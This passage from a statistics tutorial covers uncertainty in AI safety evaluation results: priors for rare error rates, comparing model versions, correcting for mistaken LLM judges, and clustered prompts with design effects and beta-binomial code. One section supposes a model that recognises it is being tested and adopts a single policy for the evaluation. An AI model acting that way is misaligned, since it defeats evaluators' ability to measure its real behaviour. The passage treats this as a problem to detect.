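Abbott and Machta (2023), in *Far from Asymptopia*, argue that the Jeffreys prior fails in complex models for a different reason, which is that it implicitly assumes unlimited data. As with a single error rate, the prior is the same for 10 observations as for 10 million. In many scientific models, the data determine a few combinations of parameters well and reveal almost nothing about the rest. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to volume, measured by Fisher distance in every direction, including directions too short for the experiment to detect. It therefore favours regions where these undetectable directions are widest.

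Their main example is a radioactive source whose signal is the sum of several decaying components. They fitted models with different numbers of decay rates to the same 26 noisy measurements. With 3 decay rates, the Jeffreys prior gave a reasonable fit. With 26, it pulled the posterior more than 20 standard deviations away from the best fit, even though the extra parameters could barely affect the predictions.

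Abbott and Machta instead recommend the prior that maximises the expected information from the data the experimenter will actually collect. This is Bernardo's criterion without the infinite repetition. Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2018) computed such priors for a binomial rate in *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model*. Each prior allows only a finite number of rates. That number grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the number of trials, and the priors approach Beta(1/2, 1/2) as trials accumulate.

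A prior confined to a few rates is awkward for a release decision, because the probability of exceeding the limit depends on which of those rates lie above it. Such a prior is also hard to compute for complex models. In *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021) propose an approximation that is easier to sample from, the "projected maximum likelihood" prior. It takes the best-fitting parameters for each possible dataset and weights them by the probability of that dataset under those parameters.

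These priors do not solve the 50-category problem. Ten prompts are enough to tell several error rates apart in each category, so there is no category whose rate the priors can ignore as undetectable. When categories are independent, a prior that treats them independently also maximises the expected information. Using the approximation by Quinn and colleagues in each category would put the average error rate at 2.0%, less than half the Jeffreys figure but still 20 times the pooled one.

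### Comparing two models

A comparison of two models involves only two error rates, so the imaginary counts distort the result very little. Suppose the old version of a model fails on 10 of 500 prompts and the new version fails on 4. If only these totals are available, the analyst can draw random values for the old and new rates from Beta(10.5, 490.5) and Beta(4.5, 496.5). The new rate is lower in about 95% of draws, compared with about 94% under the flat priors that Bowyer and colleagues use for such comparisons. The same draws provide an interval for the difference between the rates or the odds ratio.

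When both versions answer the same prompts, the failure totals don't show how many prompts the update fixed and how many it broke. If the new version's 4 failures are all on prompts that the old version also failed, the update fixed 6 prompts and broke none. If the two sets of failures do not overlap, the update fixed 10 and broke 4.

Only the prompts on which the versions disagree help determine which is better. A result from Berger and colleagues for cells with a natural order gives a suitable prior. The analyst first asks whether both versions fail, then whether neither does, and finally which one fails. The probability at each step, given the earlier answers, has the reference prior Beta(1/2, 1/2). The posterior for the share of disagreements that favour the new version is therefore Beta(6.5, 0.5) in the first case and Beta(10.5, 4.5) in the second. The new version is better if this share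 exceeds one half, which has a probability of 99.7% in the first case and 94.7% in the second.

Bowyer and colleagues model paired results using the two rates and the correlation between them. They draw 10,000 sets of values from the prior and weight each by its likelihood. Arawjo criticises this method for deteriorating beyond about 125 items, and his simulations show problems with even fewer. When two models were equally good, a test at the 5% level wrongly found a difference in 2% of comparisons with 20 items and 9% with 100. The method's 95% intervals were more reliable, with 95.7% coverage at 100 items.

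The likely cause is the sampling, not the use of a prior. As data accumulate, fewer of the 10,000 draws fit them, until the posterior depends on only a handful. The beta calculation for disagreements needs no draws, so it avoids this problem.

Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval for paired pass-or-fail results because its coverage never fell below 90% in any scenario he tried. The method adds one to each of the two disagreement counts before applying a normal approximation. For the update that fixed 6 prompts and broke none, the interval for the improvement is 0.1 to 2.3 percentage points. For the update that fixed 10 and broke 4, it is −0.4 to 2.8 points, which includes zero.

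### F1 scores

Developers often grade a filter for harmful prompts by its F1 score, which combines the harmful prompts it catches (TP), the harmful prompts it misses (FN) and its false alarms (FP):

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

Bowyer and colleagues use a flat prior on the probabilities of the four possible outcomes, including harmless prompts that the filter correctly lets through. This adds one to each count. If a filter catches 4 harmful prompts, misses 1 and wrongly flags 1 harmless prompt, its F1 score is 80%, but the posterior median under the flat prior is 72%. The Jeffreys prior adds one half to each count and gives a median of 76%.

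F1 depends only on the share T = TP/(TP + FP + FN), through the formula F1 = 2T/(1 + T), so we only need to choose a prior for T. The result for ordered cells gives T the reference prior Beta(1/2, 1/2). The posterior for T is Beta(4.5, 2.5), and the median F1 score is 79%.

### Correcting for a scorer that makes mistakes

Evaluators often use a language model to decide which responses are failures. The number of responses it flags then depends on three unknown rates. One is the error rate p. The others are the scorer's sensitivity, which is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of safe responses it leaves unflagged. The flagged rate q includes failures that the scorer catches and safe responses that it flags by mistake:

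q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p)(1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in p gives

q = (1 − specificity) + p(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and therefore

p = (q + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The scorer must do better than chance for the denominator to be positive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the equivalent formula for accuracy and traces it to Rogan and Gladen (1978).

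If a scorer with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 1.5% of responses, the estimated error rate is 0.005/0.89, or about 0.56%. The raw 1.5% is almost three times this estimate because about two thirds of the flags are false alarms.

When nearly all responses are safe, the corrected estimate depends heavily on the specificity. A specificity of 99.5% would double the estimate to 1.1%, and a specificity of 98.5% would reduce it to zero. Changing the sensitivity from 90% to 80% would raise the estimate only to 0.63%.

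Evaluators have to estimate both scorer rates from responses that people have graded, which adds uncertainty. If people graded m₁ failures and m₀ safe responses, and the scorer rated n test responses, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + p² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Suppose the scorer flags 15 of 1,000 test responses. Among responses graded by people, it flagged 2 of 200 safe ones and 45 of 50 failures. Uncertainty about the scorer raises the standard error of the estimated failure rate from 0.43 to 0.90 percentage points. Almost all of the increase comes from uncertainty about the specificity, the share of safe responses the scorer leaves unflagged.

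The table gives 95% intervals for this example. The Bayesian column uses a separate Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior for each unknown rate. The last column uses Lee and colleagues' method, which adjusts the counts, applies a normal approximation, and cuts off impossible values.

| Treatment of the scorer | Bayesian interval for p | Interval of Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Never makes mistakes | 0.9% to 2.4% | 0.9% to 2.5% |
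| Sensitivity and specificity known exactly | 0.0% to 1.5% | 0.0% to 1.7% |
| Both estimated from the 250 graded responses | 0.0% to 1.9% | 0.0% to 2.3% |

Estimating the scorer's rates raises the posterior probability that p exceeds 2% from 0.3% to about 1.7%. It also moves the upper end of Lee and colleagues' interval past the 2% limit. Scoring more test responses with the same scorer cannot remove the uncertainty about its rates, because only human grading provides information about the scorer. Repeated ratings of one response are correlated, so they do not count as independent evidence.

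The proportion of failures can differ between the graded responses and the test, but the scorer's sensitivity and specificity have to be the same in both. If the graded safe responses are mostly plain refusals and the test produces borderline answers, the scorer's false-alarm rate in the test may be higher than estimated.

Scoring mistakes also affect comparisons between models. Suppose two models both have an error rate of 0.56%, but the scorer wrongly flags 1% of the first model's safe responses and, because of the second model's style, 1.5% of the second's. The scorer will then flag 1.5% of all the first model's responses and 2.0% of the second's, and a large enough test would find this difference statistically significant. Arawjo therefore warns researchers never to run significance tests on raw judge scores, even when the judge agrees closely with people, and recommends correcting the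 scores with a set of human-graded items.

When failures are rare, it often takes less work to have people check every flagged response, of which there are only 15 in the example. Checking removes the false alarms, so the evaluator only has to allow for failures that the scorer missed. If 5 of the 15 are real failures, the Jeffreys interval for 5 failures in 1,000 is 0.19% to 1.09%. Dividing by a sensitivity of 90% gives 0.2% to 1.2%, which is narrower than any of the corrected intervals in the table. The sensitivity is harder to check because that requires a collection of known failures. If those are easier to recognise than the failures in the test, the scorer will miss more than the estimate allows for, and the corrected error rate will be too low.

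## Testing whether the items are independent

Most real suites break the i.i.d. assumption behind the binomial calculation, because their items are related and differ in difficulty. Some violations make the interval too wide and others too narrow, so the evaluator has to know which ones apply before correcting the interval.

| Violation | Quantity of interest | Binomial interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent items of unequal difficulty | Error rate on these exact items | Too wide |
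| Independent items of unequal difficulty | Error rate on new items of the same sort | About right |
| Items that share a template or passage | Error rate on new items from new templates or passages | Too narrow |
| Repeated answers to one prompt, counted as separate items | Error rate on new prompts | Too narrow |
| A cause that affects the whole suite | Error rate in use | Too narrow, by an amount that a single run does not reveal |

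### Items of unequal difficulty

Let θᵢ be the probability that the model fails on item i of a fixed benchmark, and let p̄ be the average of these probabilities. If the answers are independent, the variance of the observed error rate is

(1/n²) Σ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ) = [p̄(1 − p̄) − V]/n ≤ p̄(1 − p̄)/n

Here V is the variance of θᵢ across the items. The first step holds because the average of θᵢ² is p̄² + V. Since V is never negative, the binomial formula on the right overstates the variance unless every item is equally difficult.

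Suppose that in version B of the 500-prompt suite, where all four failures come from one template, the model fails 40% of the time on each of that template's ten paraphrases and never on the other 490 prompts. Over many reruns of the same suite, the reported rate would have a standard error of 0.31 percentage points, while the binomial formula gives 0.40.

The inequality does not apply to the generalised error rate. An item drawn at random fails with probability p, however much difficulty varies, so the number of failures in a single run on independently drawn items is exactly binomial. Unequal difficulty alone therefore does not threaten the release decision, though drawing items in related groups does.

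### Deriving the design effect

Ten paraphrases of one template form a cluster, a group of items that are likely to succeed or fail together. Suppose a suite has J clusters of m items each, so that n = Jm. If each failure is scored as 1 and each pass as 0, each result has variance σ² = p(1 − p). Let ρ, the intraclass correlation, be the correlation between two results in the same cluster, and assume that results in different clusters are uncorrelated.

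The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. There are n individual variances of σ². Each item also has m − 1 partners in its cluster, which gives n(m − 1) ordered pairs with a covariance of ρσ². The variance of the failure count is therefore nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ², and dividing by n² gives the variance of the observed rate:

Var(p̂) = (σ²/n)[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

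The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish described in 1965. It multiplies the variance, so the standard error grows by its square root. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

If the correlation is ρ, a model that fails on one paraphrase has probability p + ρ(1 − p) of failing on another from the same template. This probability rises from p when ρ is 0 to 100% when ρ is 1. With ρ = 1, the 500 prompts give only as much information as 50 independent prompts, one for each template. A model with a true error rate of 2% would then have a 36% chance of passing the whole suite, compared with 1 in 24,000 if all 500 prompts were independent. Kaur points out that any positive ρ makes a run with no failures more likely.

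When clusters differ in size, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) recommends using the average size for m as a reasonable approximation. This approximation can be poor if one cluster is much larger than the rest. The exact replacement for m is the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by n. For a suite with one template of 100 prompts and forty templates of 10, the average size is 12.2 but the exact value is 28. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 2.1 using the average and 3.7 using the exact value.

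### Estimating ρ step by step

Analysis of variance estimates ρ by comparing how much results differ between templates with how much they differ within them. These are the steps for version B:

1. Calculate the failure rate in each template, p̂ⱼ, and the overall rate, p̂. One template has a rate of 40%, the other 49 have a rate of 0%, and the overall rate is 0.8%.
2. Calculate the mean square between templates, MSB = m Σ(p̂ⱼ − p̂)²/(J − 1). This is 10 × 0.1568/49 = 0.0320.
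3. Calculate the mean square within templates, MSW = m Σp̂ⱼ(1 − p̂ⱼ)/(n − J). This is 10 × 0.24/450 = 0.00533.
4. Estimate ρ as (MSB − MSW)/(MSB + (m − 1)MSW). This is 0.0267/0.0800, or 1/3.
5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 1/3 = 4, and the effective sample size is 500/4 = 125.

The formula works because MSB averages σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ] and MSW averages σ²(1 − ρ). The numerator in step 4 therefore estimates mρσ², and the denominator estimates mσ².

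If the prompts are independent, the four failures give a standard error of 0.40 points. A design effect of 4 doubles this to 0.80 points, which is the standard error for a new suite with new templates and the one that matters for the release decision. For a rerun of the same prompts, the standard error is 0.31 points if the failing template's prompts fail 40% of the time.

In version A, four templates have one failure each. MSB is 0.0075, MSW is 0.0080, and the estimate of ρ is −0.006. Small negative estimates are common when the true value is zero. There is no obvious reason for results to differ more among paraphrases of one template than among unrelated prompts, so the analyst can set ρ to zero and keep the effective sample size at 500.

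*Neighborhood clustering of non-communicable diseases*, a health study from Tanzania, uses the same estimator and cites evidence that it performs well for yes-or-no outcomes across a wide range of correlations and cluster sizes. According to *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, the estimator gives values that are too low on average, which would make the corrected error bars slightly too narrow.

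### How little four failures reveal about ρ

Four failures can fall into the 50 templates in five patterns. If the prompts are independent and equally difficult, every set of four prompts is equally likely to be the set that fails, so the probability of each pattern is the fraction of those sets that produce it.

| Failures in each affected template | Estimate of ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Probability of the pattern if prompts are independent |
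|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (version A) | −0.006, set to 0 | 1.0 | 500 | 89.5% |
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 343 | 10.3% |
| 2, 2 | 0.11 | 2.0 | 254 | 0.10% |
| 3, 1 | 0.16 | 2.5 | 202 | 0.11% |
| 4 (version B) | 0.33 | 4.0 | 125 | 0.0004% |

Version B is very strong evidence against independence, since all four failures would fall in one template only about once in 245,000 times if the items were independent. But it is weak evidence about the size of ρ, because moving a single failure to another template would halve the estimate. Removing the affected template would leave no failures, so both mean squares would be zero and the formula would give 0/0. The same happens in any run with no failures, so an evaluator whose model passed every prompt has to get ρ from another source.

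The pattern in version A also does not establish that the suite is as informative as 500 independent prompts, because correlated items can produce the same pattern. Suppose the average error rate is 0.8% and the templates' failure probabilities follow a beta distribution. If ρ is 0.1, the effective sample size is 263, and when there are four failures, they land in four different templates 26% of the time. If ρ is 0.25, the effective sample size is 154, and this happens about 5% of the time.

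Having few clusters causes similar trouble even when failures are common. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns school mathematics problems into templates and varies the names and numbers. Qiu estimated ρ 20 times, each time from the templates of 15 randomly selected original problems. The estimates mostly lay between 0.66 and 0.85 for the single-attempt success rate, but ranged from 0.00 to 0.61 for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. With ten variants per template, the second range implies a design effect anywhere from 1 (no clustering) to 6.5.

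*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) cites a rule of thumb that cluster-based standard errors need about 50 clusters to be trustworthy. For smaller numbers, Anglin multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96/t)², where t is the 97.5% quantile of Student's t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom and J is the number of clusters. The factor is 0.95 for 50 clusters and 0.50 for five. In Anglin's simulations with 20 authors and about 30 texts from each, 95% intervals adjusted only for the effective sample size had 93.0% coverage, and the extra factor raised this to 94.7%. The factor depends only on the number of clusters, so it cannot correct for having too few failures. Version B has 50 templates, so its factor is 0.95, even though one template supplies all the information about ρ.

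### The ceiling of 1/ρ

If every pair of items in a suite has the same correlation ρ, the whole suite is a single cluster and m equals n. The effective sample size is then

n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] = 1/[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As n grows, the term (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero, so the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ from below. A correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in any pair of items, limits every suite to fewer than 100 effective items. At that correlation, 500 prompts count as 83 effective items and 10,000 count as 99.

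Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, rearranges the formula to find how many items an evaluator needs for an effective sample size of n₀:

n = n₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − n₀ρ)

With ρ = 0.01, an effective sample of 90 requires 891 items, a sample of 99 requires 9,801, and no finite number gives 100. Lee studies votes in which people choose the better of two models' answers. Detecting a 55% preference with 90% power requires 1,051 votes if they are independent, and 1,174 if every pair of votes has a correlation of 0.0001. If the correlation is 0.001, no number of votes is enough, because the effective sample can't exceed 1,000.

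The effective sample size of a suite of separate clusters has a higher ceiling, J/ρ. For version B this is 50 × 3, or 150, and the effective sample size is already 125. Writing a hundred paraphrases of each template instead of ten would take 5,000 prompts and raise it only to 147. Doubling the number of templates, with ten paraphrases each, would take 1,000 prompts and raise it to 250.

### Causes shared by the whole suite

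A correlation between all items can come from one faulty scorer or from a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. The estimation steps above cannot detect either cause, because they compare clusters and here there is only one. If the long-run error rate is 2% and a shared cause produces ρ = 0.01, that cause shifts the error rate of an entire run up or down with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. An evaluator with a single run cannot detect this shift because there is no other run to compare it with.

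Kaur considers the extreme case, in which a model adopts a single policy for the whole evaluation once it infers that it is being tested. All the answers then depend on that policy, so the evaluator can't learn more about the model's behaviour in ordinary use by adding prompts than the policy itself reveals.

To test for a shared cause of errors, the evaluator has to vary the suspected cause, because repeating the suite with that cause unchanged would not reveal it. For example, people could grade a sample of the responses, or the evaluator could mix in prompts from real conversations that do not look like a test. If the two sets of items are otherwise comparable, a clear difference in their error rates is evidence of a shared cause. Similar error rates are evidence against only the causes that the evaluator varied.

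### Published values of ρ

Measured correlations range from almost zero to about 0.9. Qiu's median estimate for GSM-Symbolic templates was 0.74. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 10 templates instead of 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score rose from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points. The usual 95% interval hardly widened, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

The correlation was much lower in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. For a typical AI system, differences between repositories accounted for about 3% of the variance in results, and only 1.2% after Qiu allowed for task difficulty. Drawing five tasks from each of eight repositories even reduced the error slightly, giving a standard deviation 4% lower than drawing 40 tasks at random. Only ten repositories had at least five tasks, so each grouped draw covered eight of those ten. The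 design effect formula assumes an unlimited supply of clusters, so it overstates the variance when a suite uses most of a small supply.

A small ρ can still matter if the clusters are large. MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, or about 859 per subject. A correlation of 0.001 within subjects would give a design effect of 1.86. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared neighbouring models in the top ten. The benchmark was too small to separate four of the nine pairs reliably when treating the questions as independent, and six when accounting for clustering by subject.

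*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the highest values of ρ, an average of 0.896 across models. The benchmark has 5,180 multiple-choice questions of its main type, generated from 118 expert rules for maintaining industrial equipment. The paper gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130.

Other results in the same paper point to a much smaller correlation. The intervals De Silva and colleagues computed with rules as the unit are 3.2 times as wide as those with questions as the unit, which corresponds to a design effect of about 10. Accuracy varies between rules with a standard deviation of 0.22, which implies a ρ of about 0.2. If ρ were near 0.9, a model would get all or none of the questions right for most rules, but this happened in only 7.3% of rule-model combinations. The reported 0.896 may instead be the reliability of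 a rule's average over some 45 questions, which would be close to 0.9 for these data. With ρ near 0.2, the effective sample size would be about 500. Clustering still changes the conclusions, because the p-value for the difference between the top two models rises from 0.15 with questions as the unit to 0.51 with rules.

Repeated ratings by an AI judge are also strongly correlated. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models judge whether answers matched a reference, with ten ratings per answer and three versions of the instructions. On the benchmark's balanced test set, the correlation ρ between ratings was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Zhang and Martinez calculated ρ separately for correct and incorrect answers, so it measures the judge's tendency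 to repeat its mistakes. For a judge with ρ = 0.503, twenty ratings would be worth 1.89 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth 1.99. Across all the settings they tested, including a harder test set, an unlimited number of ratings would never be worth more than 3.13 independent ones.

Clustering by prompt hardly affects the standard errors, however, for votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to their own prompts. Lee compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow any correlation between votes on the same prompt. The median ratio was 1.000, and 99% of the ratios were below 1.001. Visitors rarely reuse a prompt, so nearly every cluster contains one vote and the design effect is about 1 whatever the value of ρ. The comparison does not cover other kinds of clustering, such as several votes by the same person.

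None of these figures comes from a safety suite with an error rate near 1%, and ρ can change with the error rate and with how the evaluator wrote the items. The figures are a reason to look for clustering, but a developer should not use one in a release calculation without testing how much the result depends on it.

### Choosing the clusters

A high ρ does not always call for a correction. Qiu divided MATH-500, a set of competition problems, into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty, which gave a ρ of 0.40. In one simulation, each new suite used problems from only 12 combinations. The pilot correlation predicted a standard deviation 3.14 times that of a suite with a fixed mix, and the measured ratio was 2.87. In a second simulation, every suite had the same mix of combinations, and the ordinary 95% interval had 99% coverage without correction.

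The relevant clusters are therefore the groups that would change if the evaluator built the suite again. In the 500-prompt example, the clusters are the templates, because a new suite would have new ones. Harm categories would not count as clusters if every suite covered the same categories in the same proportions.

### Prompts, responses and campaigns

Sometimes readers cannot tell from a published result what the evaluator counted. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 (2023). The test used 328 prompts, and the card reports four cases in which a response was more harmful than a standard refusal. If these were four of the 328 prompts, the exact 95% interval is 0.33% to 3.09%. However, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so the four cases could instead be out of 1,640 responses.

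Dividing the four flagged prompts by 1,640 responses would mix two units. If the card counted a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, and the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.22%. The rate per prompt would then measure how often five attempts produce at least one harmful response. Kaur argues that the rate per response is the one that matters for deployment, because users receive single responses. The card doesn't give enough information to calculate that rate.

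Treating the 1,640 responses as independent would also be wrong. According to Kaur, the card mentions one flagged prompt that disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses, far above the average rate. Readers could have calculated both the rate per response and ρ if they had known the number of harmful responses to each prompt.

Tests by human attackers need an even larger unit. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, adapting each one to the previous answer, has run one trial, because every probe depends on those before it. A second trial requires a different operator or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first.

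## Estimating the error rate from correlated items

The binomial calculation gives a 1.7% probability that the true error rate exceeds the 2% limit, whether the four failures come from four templates (version A) or from one (version B). Several methods account for the templates, and those that produce a probability give about 8% to 20% for version B, so a developer with a 5% tolerance would no longer release the model.

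### Counting templates instead of prompts

The easiest method is to count failed templates, where a template fails if the model fails on at least one of its ten paraphrases. An evaluator can similarly count the scenarios in which any of several attacks succeeded. Version B failed 1 of 50 templates, so its Jeffreys posterior is Beta(1.5, 49.5), with a 95% interval of 0.2% to 9.0%. Version A failed 4 of 50, with a 95% interval of 2.8% to 17.9%.

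Both intervals estimate the chance that a new template produces at least one failure in ten paraphrases, not p, so the developer can't compare them directly with a 2% limit on p. But that chance is never below p, so an upper bound on it is also an upper bound on p. In version B that bound is 7.5%, which is too high to show that p is at most 2%. To show that this way, using the exact 95% bound, an evaluator would need 149 templates with no failures.

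To keep p as the estimand, the analyst can keep one randomly chosen paraphrase from each template, which leaves 50 independent prompts. The result for version B then depends on which paraphrase is drawn from the failing template. There is a 60% chance that the model passed the one drawn. The probability that p exceeds 2% is 15% if the model passed it and 57% if it failed.

### Putting the effective sample size into the Jeffreys formula

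Version B has an estimated intraclass correlation ρ of 1/3, a design effect of 4 and an effective sample size of 125. The analyst can divide both counts by the design effect, which turns 4 failures and 496 passes into 1 failure and 124 passes, and then add one half to each as usual. The posterior is Beta(1.5, 124.5), with a mean of 1.2% and a 95% interval from 0.09% to 3.7%. The probability that p exceeds 2% is 17%, compared with 1.7% under the binomial model. Anglin's further correction for the number of clusters reduces the effective sample size to 119 and raises the probability to about 18%. In version A the estimate of ρ is zero, so the probability stays at 1.7%.

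This method is only a heuristic, because it treats the results as one failure in 125 independent prompts, which is not the data that was observed. The design effect describes the variance of the observed rate, and the method assumes that a binomial likelihood with the same variance also has the right shape. It also treats a very uncertain estimate of ρ as exact, and ρ can't be estimated from the results when the model passes every prompt.

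The evidence for the method comes from easier cases. Anglin's corrected intervals had close to 95% coverage in simulations with an average success rate of 90% and a ρ of about 0.1. Anglin applied the correction to the normal, Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals, but not to the Jeffreys interval.

### Clustered standard errors

Miller recommends clustered standard errors for suites with related questions. The analyst subtracts the expected number of failures from the actual number in each template, squares the differences, adds them up, takes the square root and divides by the number of prompts:

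SE = √[Σ(kⱼ − mp̂)²]/n

Here kⱼ is the number of failures in template j, m is the number of paraphrases per template, and p̂ is the overall failure rate. In version B, the expected number of failures is 0.08 per template. The failing template is 3.92 above this and each of the other 49 is 0.08 below it, so the standard error is √15.68/500, or 0.79 percentage points. This is about twice the binomial standard error of 0.40. In version A, the clustered standard error is 0.38 points. *evalci* cites a finding by Miller that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones.

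The formula doesn't require an estimate of ρ, and it works for clusters of different sizes if m varies with j. But it produces a normal interval, which has the same weaknesses for rare failures. For version B, the interval runs from −0.75% to 2.35%. The method also gives no exceedance probability.

A bootstrap that resamples whole templates, available in the *evalci* software, at least avoids negative error rates. Each resample draws 50 templates with replacement, so 36% of resamples omit the failing template and a few include it three or more times. The 95% interval for version B is 0% to 2.4%, where 2.4% is the error rate when the failing template appears three times.

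Anglin found that this bootstrap had less than 90% coverage with fewer than 20 authors and about 30 texts from each. Adding an imaginary author with one success and one failure raised coverage at 20 authors to 91.7%. Also resampling each author's texts raised it to 94.7%. The imaginary failure is harder to justify in a safety test, where it would increase the failure count in version B from four to five.

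### The beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model gives every template its own failure probability θⱼ, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p:

θⱼ ~ Beta(dp, d(1 − p)), with ρ = 1/(1 + d)

The concentration d controls how similar the templates are. When d is large, every θⱼ is close to p and the results are nearly independent. When d is close to zero, the model fails on either all or none of a template's paraphrases. Averaging over θⱼ gives the probability of k failures in a template of m paraphrases:

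P(k) = C(m, k) B(dp + k, d(1 − p) + m − k)/B(dp, d(1 − p))

B is the beta function, the constant that makes a beta density integrate to 1. The likelihood for the suite is the product of these probabilities over the 50 templates. Unlike the binomial likelihood, it differs between versions A and B.

For a template with no failures, the probability simplifies to a product:

P(0) = Π (1 − pd/(d + i)), for i from 0 to m − 1

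When p is small, this is approximately 1 − p Σ d/(d + i). With ρ = 1/3, d is 2 and the sum over ten paraphrases is 4.04, so a clean template is about as informative as four independent clean prompts. Its effective sample size is only 2.5. If the analyst knew that ρ was 1/3 and used the Jeffreys prior for p, the probability that p exceeds 2% in version B would be 4.7%, compared with 17% under the heuristic.

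But the analyst doesn't know ρ. With a flat prior on ρ between 0 and 1, the posterior has to be averaged over all its possible values, and in version B many of them are above 1/3. At ρ = 2/3, for example, the probability that p exceeds 2% is 24%. The average has no simple formula, but a grid of values is enough to calculate it:

```
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import beta, betabinom

# failures in a template: number of such templates (version B)
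counts = {4: 1, 0: 49}

p = beta.ppf((np.arange(2000) + 0.5) / 2000, 0.5, 0.5)[:, None]  # Jeffreys prior
rho = (np.arange(400) + 0.5) / 400                               # flat prior
d = 1 / rho - 1

loglik = sum(t * betabinom.logpmf(k, 10, d * p, d * (1 - p))
             for k, t in counts.items())
post = np.exp(loglik - loglik.max())
risk = post[p[:, 0] > 0.02].sum() / post.sum()   # P(p > 2%)
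```

The result is 19%. The heuristic comes close because it underweights the evidence from clean templates and ignores the uncertainty about ρ, and these two errors nearly cancel. There is no reason to expect them to cancel in other suites.

| Method, applied to version B | One-sided 95% upper bound on p | P(p > 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys, ignoring templates | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Clustered standard error | 2.1% | – |
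| Bootstrap over templates | 2.4% | – |
| Jeffreys with effective sample size | 3.1% | 17% |
| Beta-binomial, flat prior on ρ | 3.6% | 19% |
| Jeffreys on template counts | 7.5% | – |

The beta distribution is an assumption about how templates vary. A cruder alternative is that most templates never cause a failure and the rest share a single failure probability. With Beta(1/2, 1/2) priors on the share of templates that can cause failures and on their failure probability, the probability that p exceeds 2% in version B is about 17%, so the shape of the distribution matters little here.

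The evaluator can also use the formula for a clean template when the model passes all 500 prompts, provided a value of ρ is available from other evidence. If ρ is 0.1, the suite is equivalent to about 350 independent clean prompts, and the Jeffreys 95% upper bound is 0.55%. If ρ is 1/3, it is equivalent to about 200, and the bound is 0.95%. The bound for 500 independent prompts is 0.38%.

Zhang and Martinez used real data to compare binomial and beta-binomial versions of a model that estimates how often an AI judge wrongly accepts an answer. The binomial version's 95% intervals missed the rate calculated from human labels in all 42 settings. The beta-binomial version allows for correlation between repeated ratings, and on the benchmark's balanced test set, 90% of its intervals contained that rate.

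### The Jeffreys prior for correlated items

These calculations use a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior for p, but that prior is derived for independent items. The Jeffreys prior depends on the Fisher information, which changes when items are correlated.

Clusters of two items are the simplest case. If each item fails with probability p and the correlation is a known ρ, the probabilities of zero, one and two failures are

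P₀ = (1 − p)(1 − (1 − ρ)p)

P₁ = 2(1 − ρ)p(1 − p)

P₂ = p(ρ + (1 − ρ)p)

The Fisher information is the sum of (dP/dp)²/P over the three outcomes. Writing v for p(1 − p), it simplifies to

I(p) = (1/v) × [ρ(2 − ρ) + 2(1 − ρ)(1 − 2ρ)v]/[ρ + (1 − ρ)²v]

For independent items the information is proportional to 1/v, so Beta(1/2, 1/2) remains the Jeffreys prior only if the second factor is constant in p. The factor is 2 at ρ = 0, where the pair is two independent items, and 1 at ρ = 1. For ρ between 0 and 1, it is constant only if (2 − ρ)(1 − ρ) = 2(1 − 2ρ), which reduces to ρ² + ρ = 0 and has no solution in that range. The Jeffreys prior for p is therefore Beta(1/2, 1/2) only when the two items are independent or always give the same result.

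The change to the prior is small. For pairs with ρ = 1/3, the factor is 1.67 near p = 0 and 1.5 at p = 50%. Because the prior density is proportional to the square root of the information, low error rates get about 5% more weight, relative to the middle of the range, than under Beta(1/2, 1/2). For pairs, this difference is at most about 6% for any ρ. For templates of ten paraphrases with ρ = 1/3, the clean-template formula gives a factor of 4.04 near p = 0, and the difference is larger but at most 27%. Beta(1/2, 1/2) is therefore a reasonable approximation if the analyst knows ρ.

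The cluster size now affects the prior. The reference prior may also depend on the sample size, because Berger and colleagues define it using repetitions of the complete dataset. When prompts are correlated, the way the information about p varies with p can change as that dataset grows. Strictly, an evaluator who adds paraphrases to each template would have to derive a new prior.

If ρ is unknown, the Jeffreys rule requires a joint prior for p and ρ. For pairs, an analyst can derive it from the three outcome probabilities. Their Jeffreys prior adds half an observation to each outcome, and converting it to p and ρ gives a density proportional to

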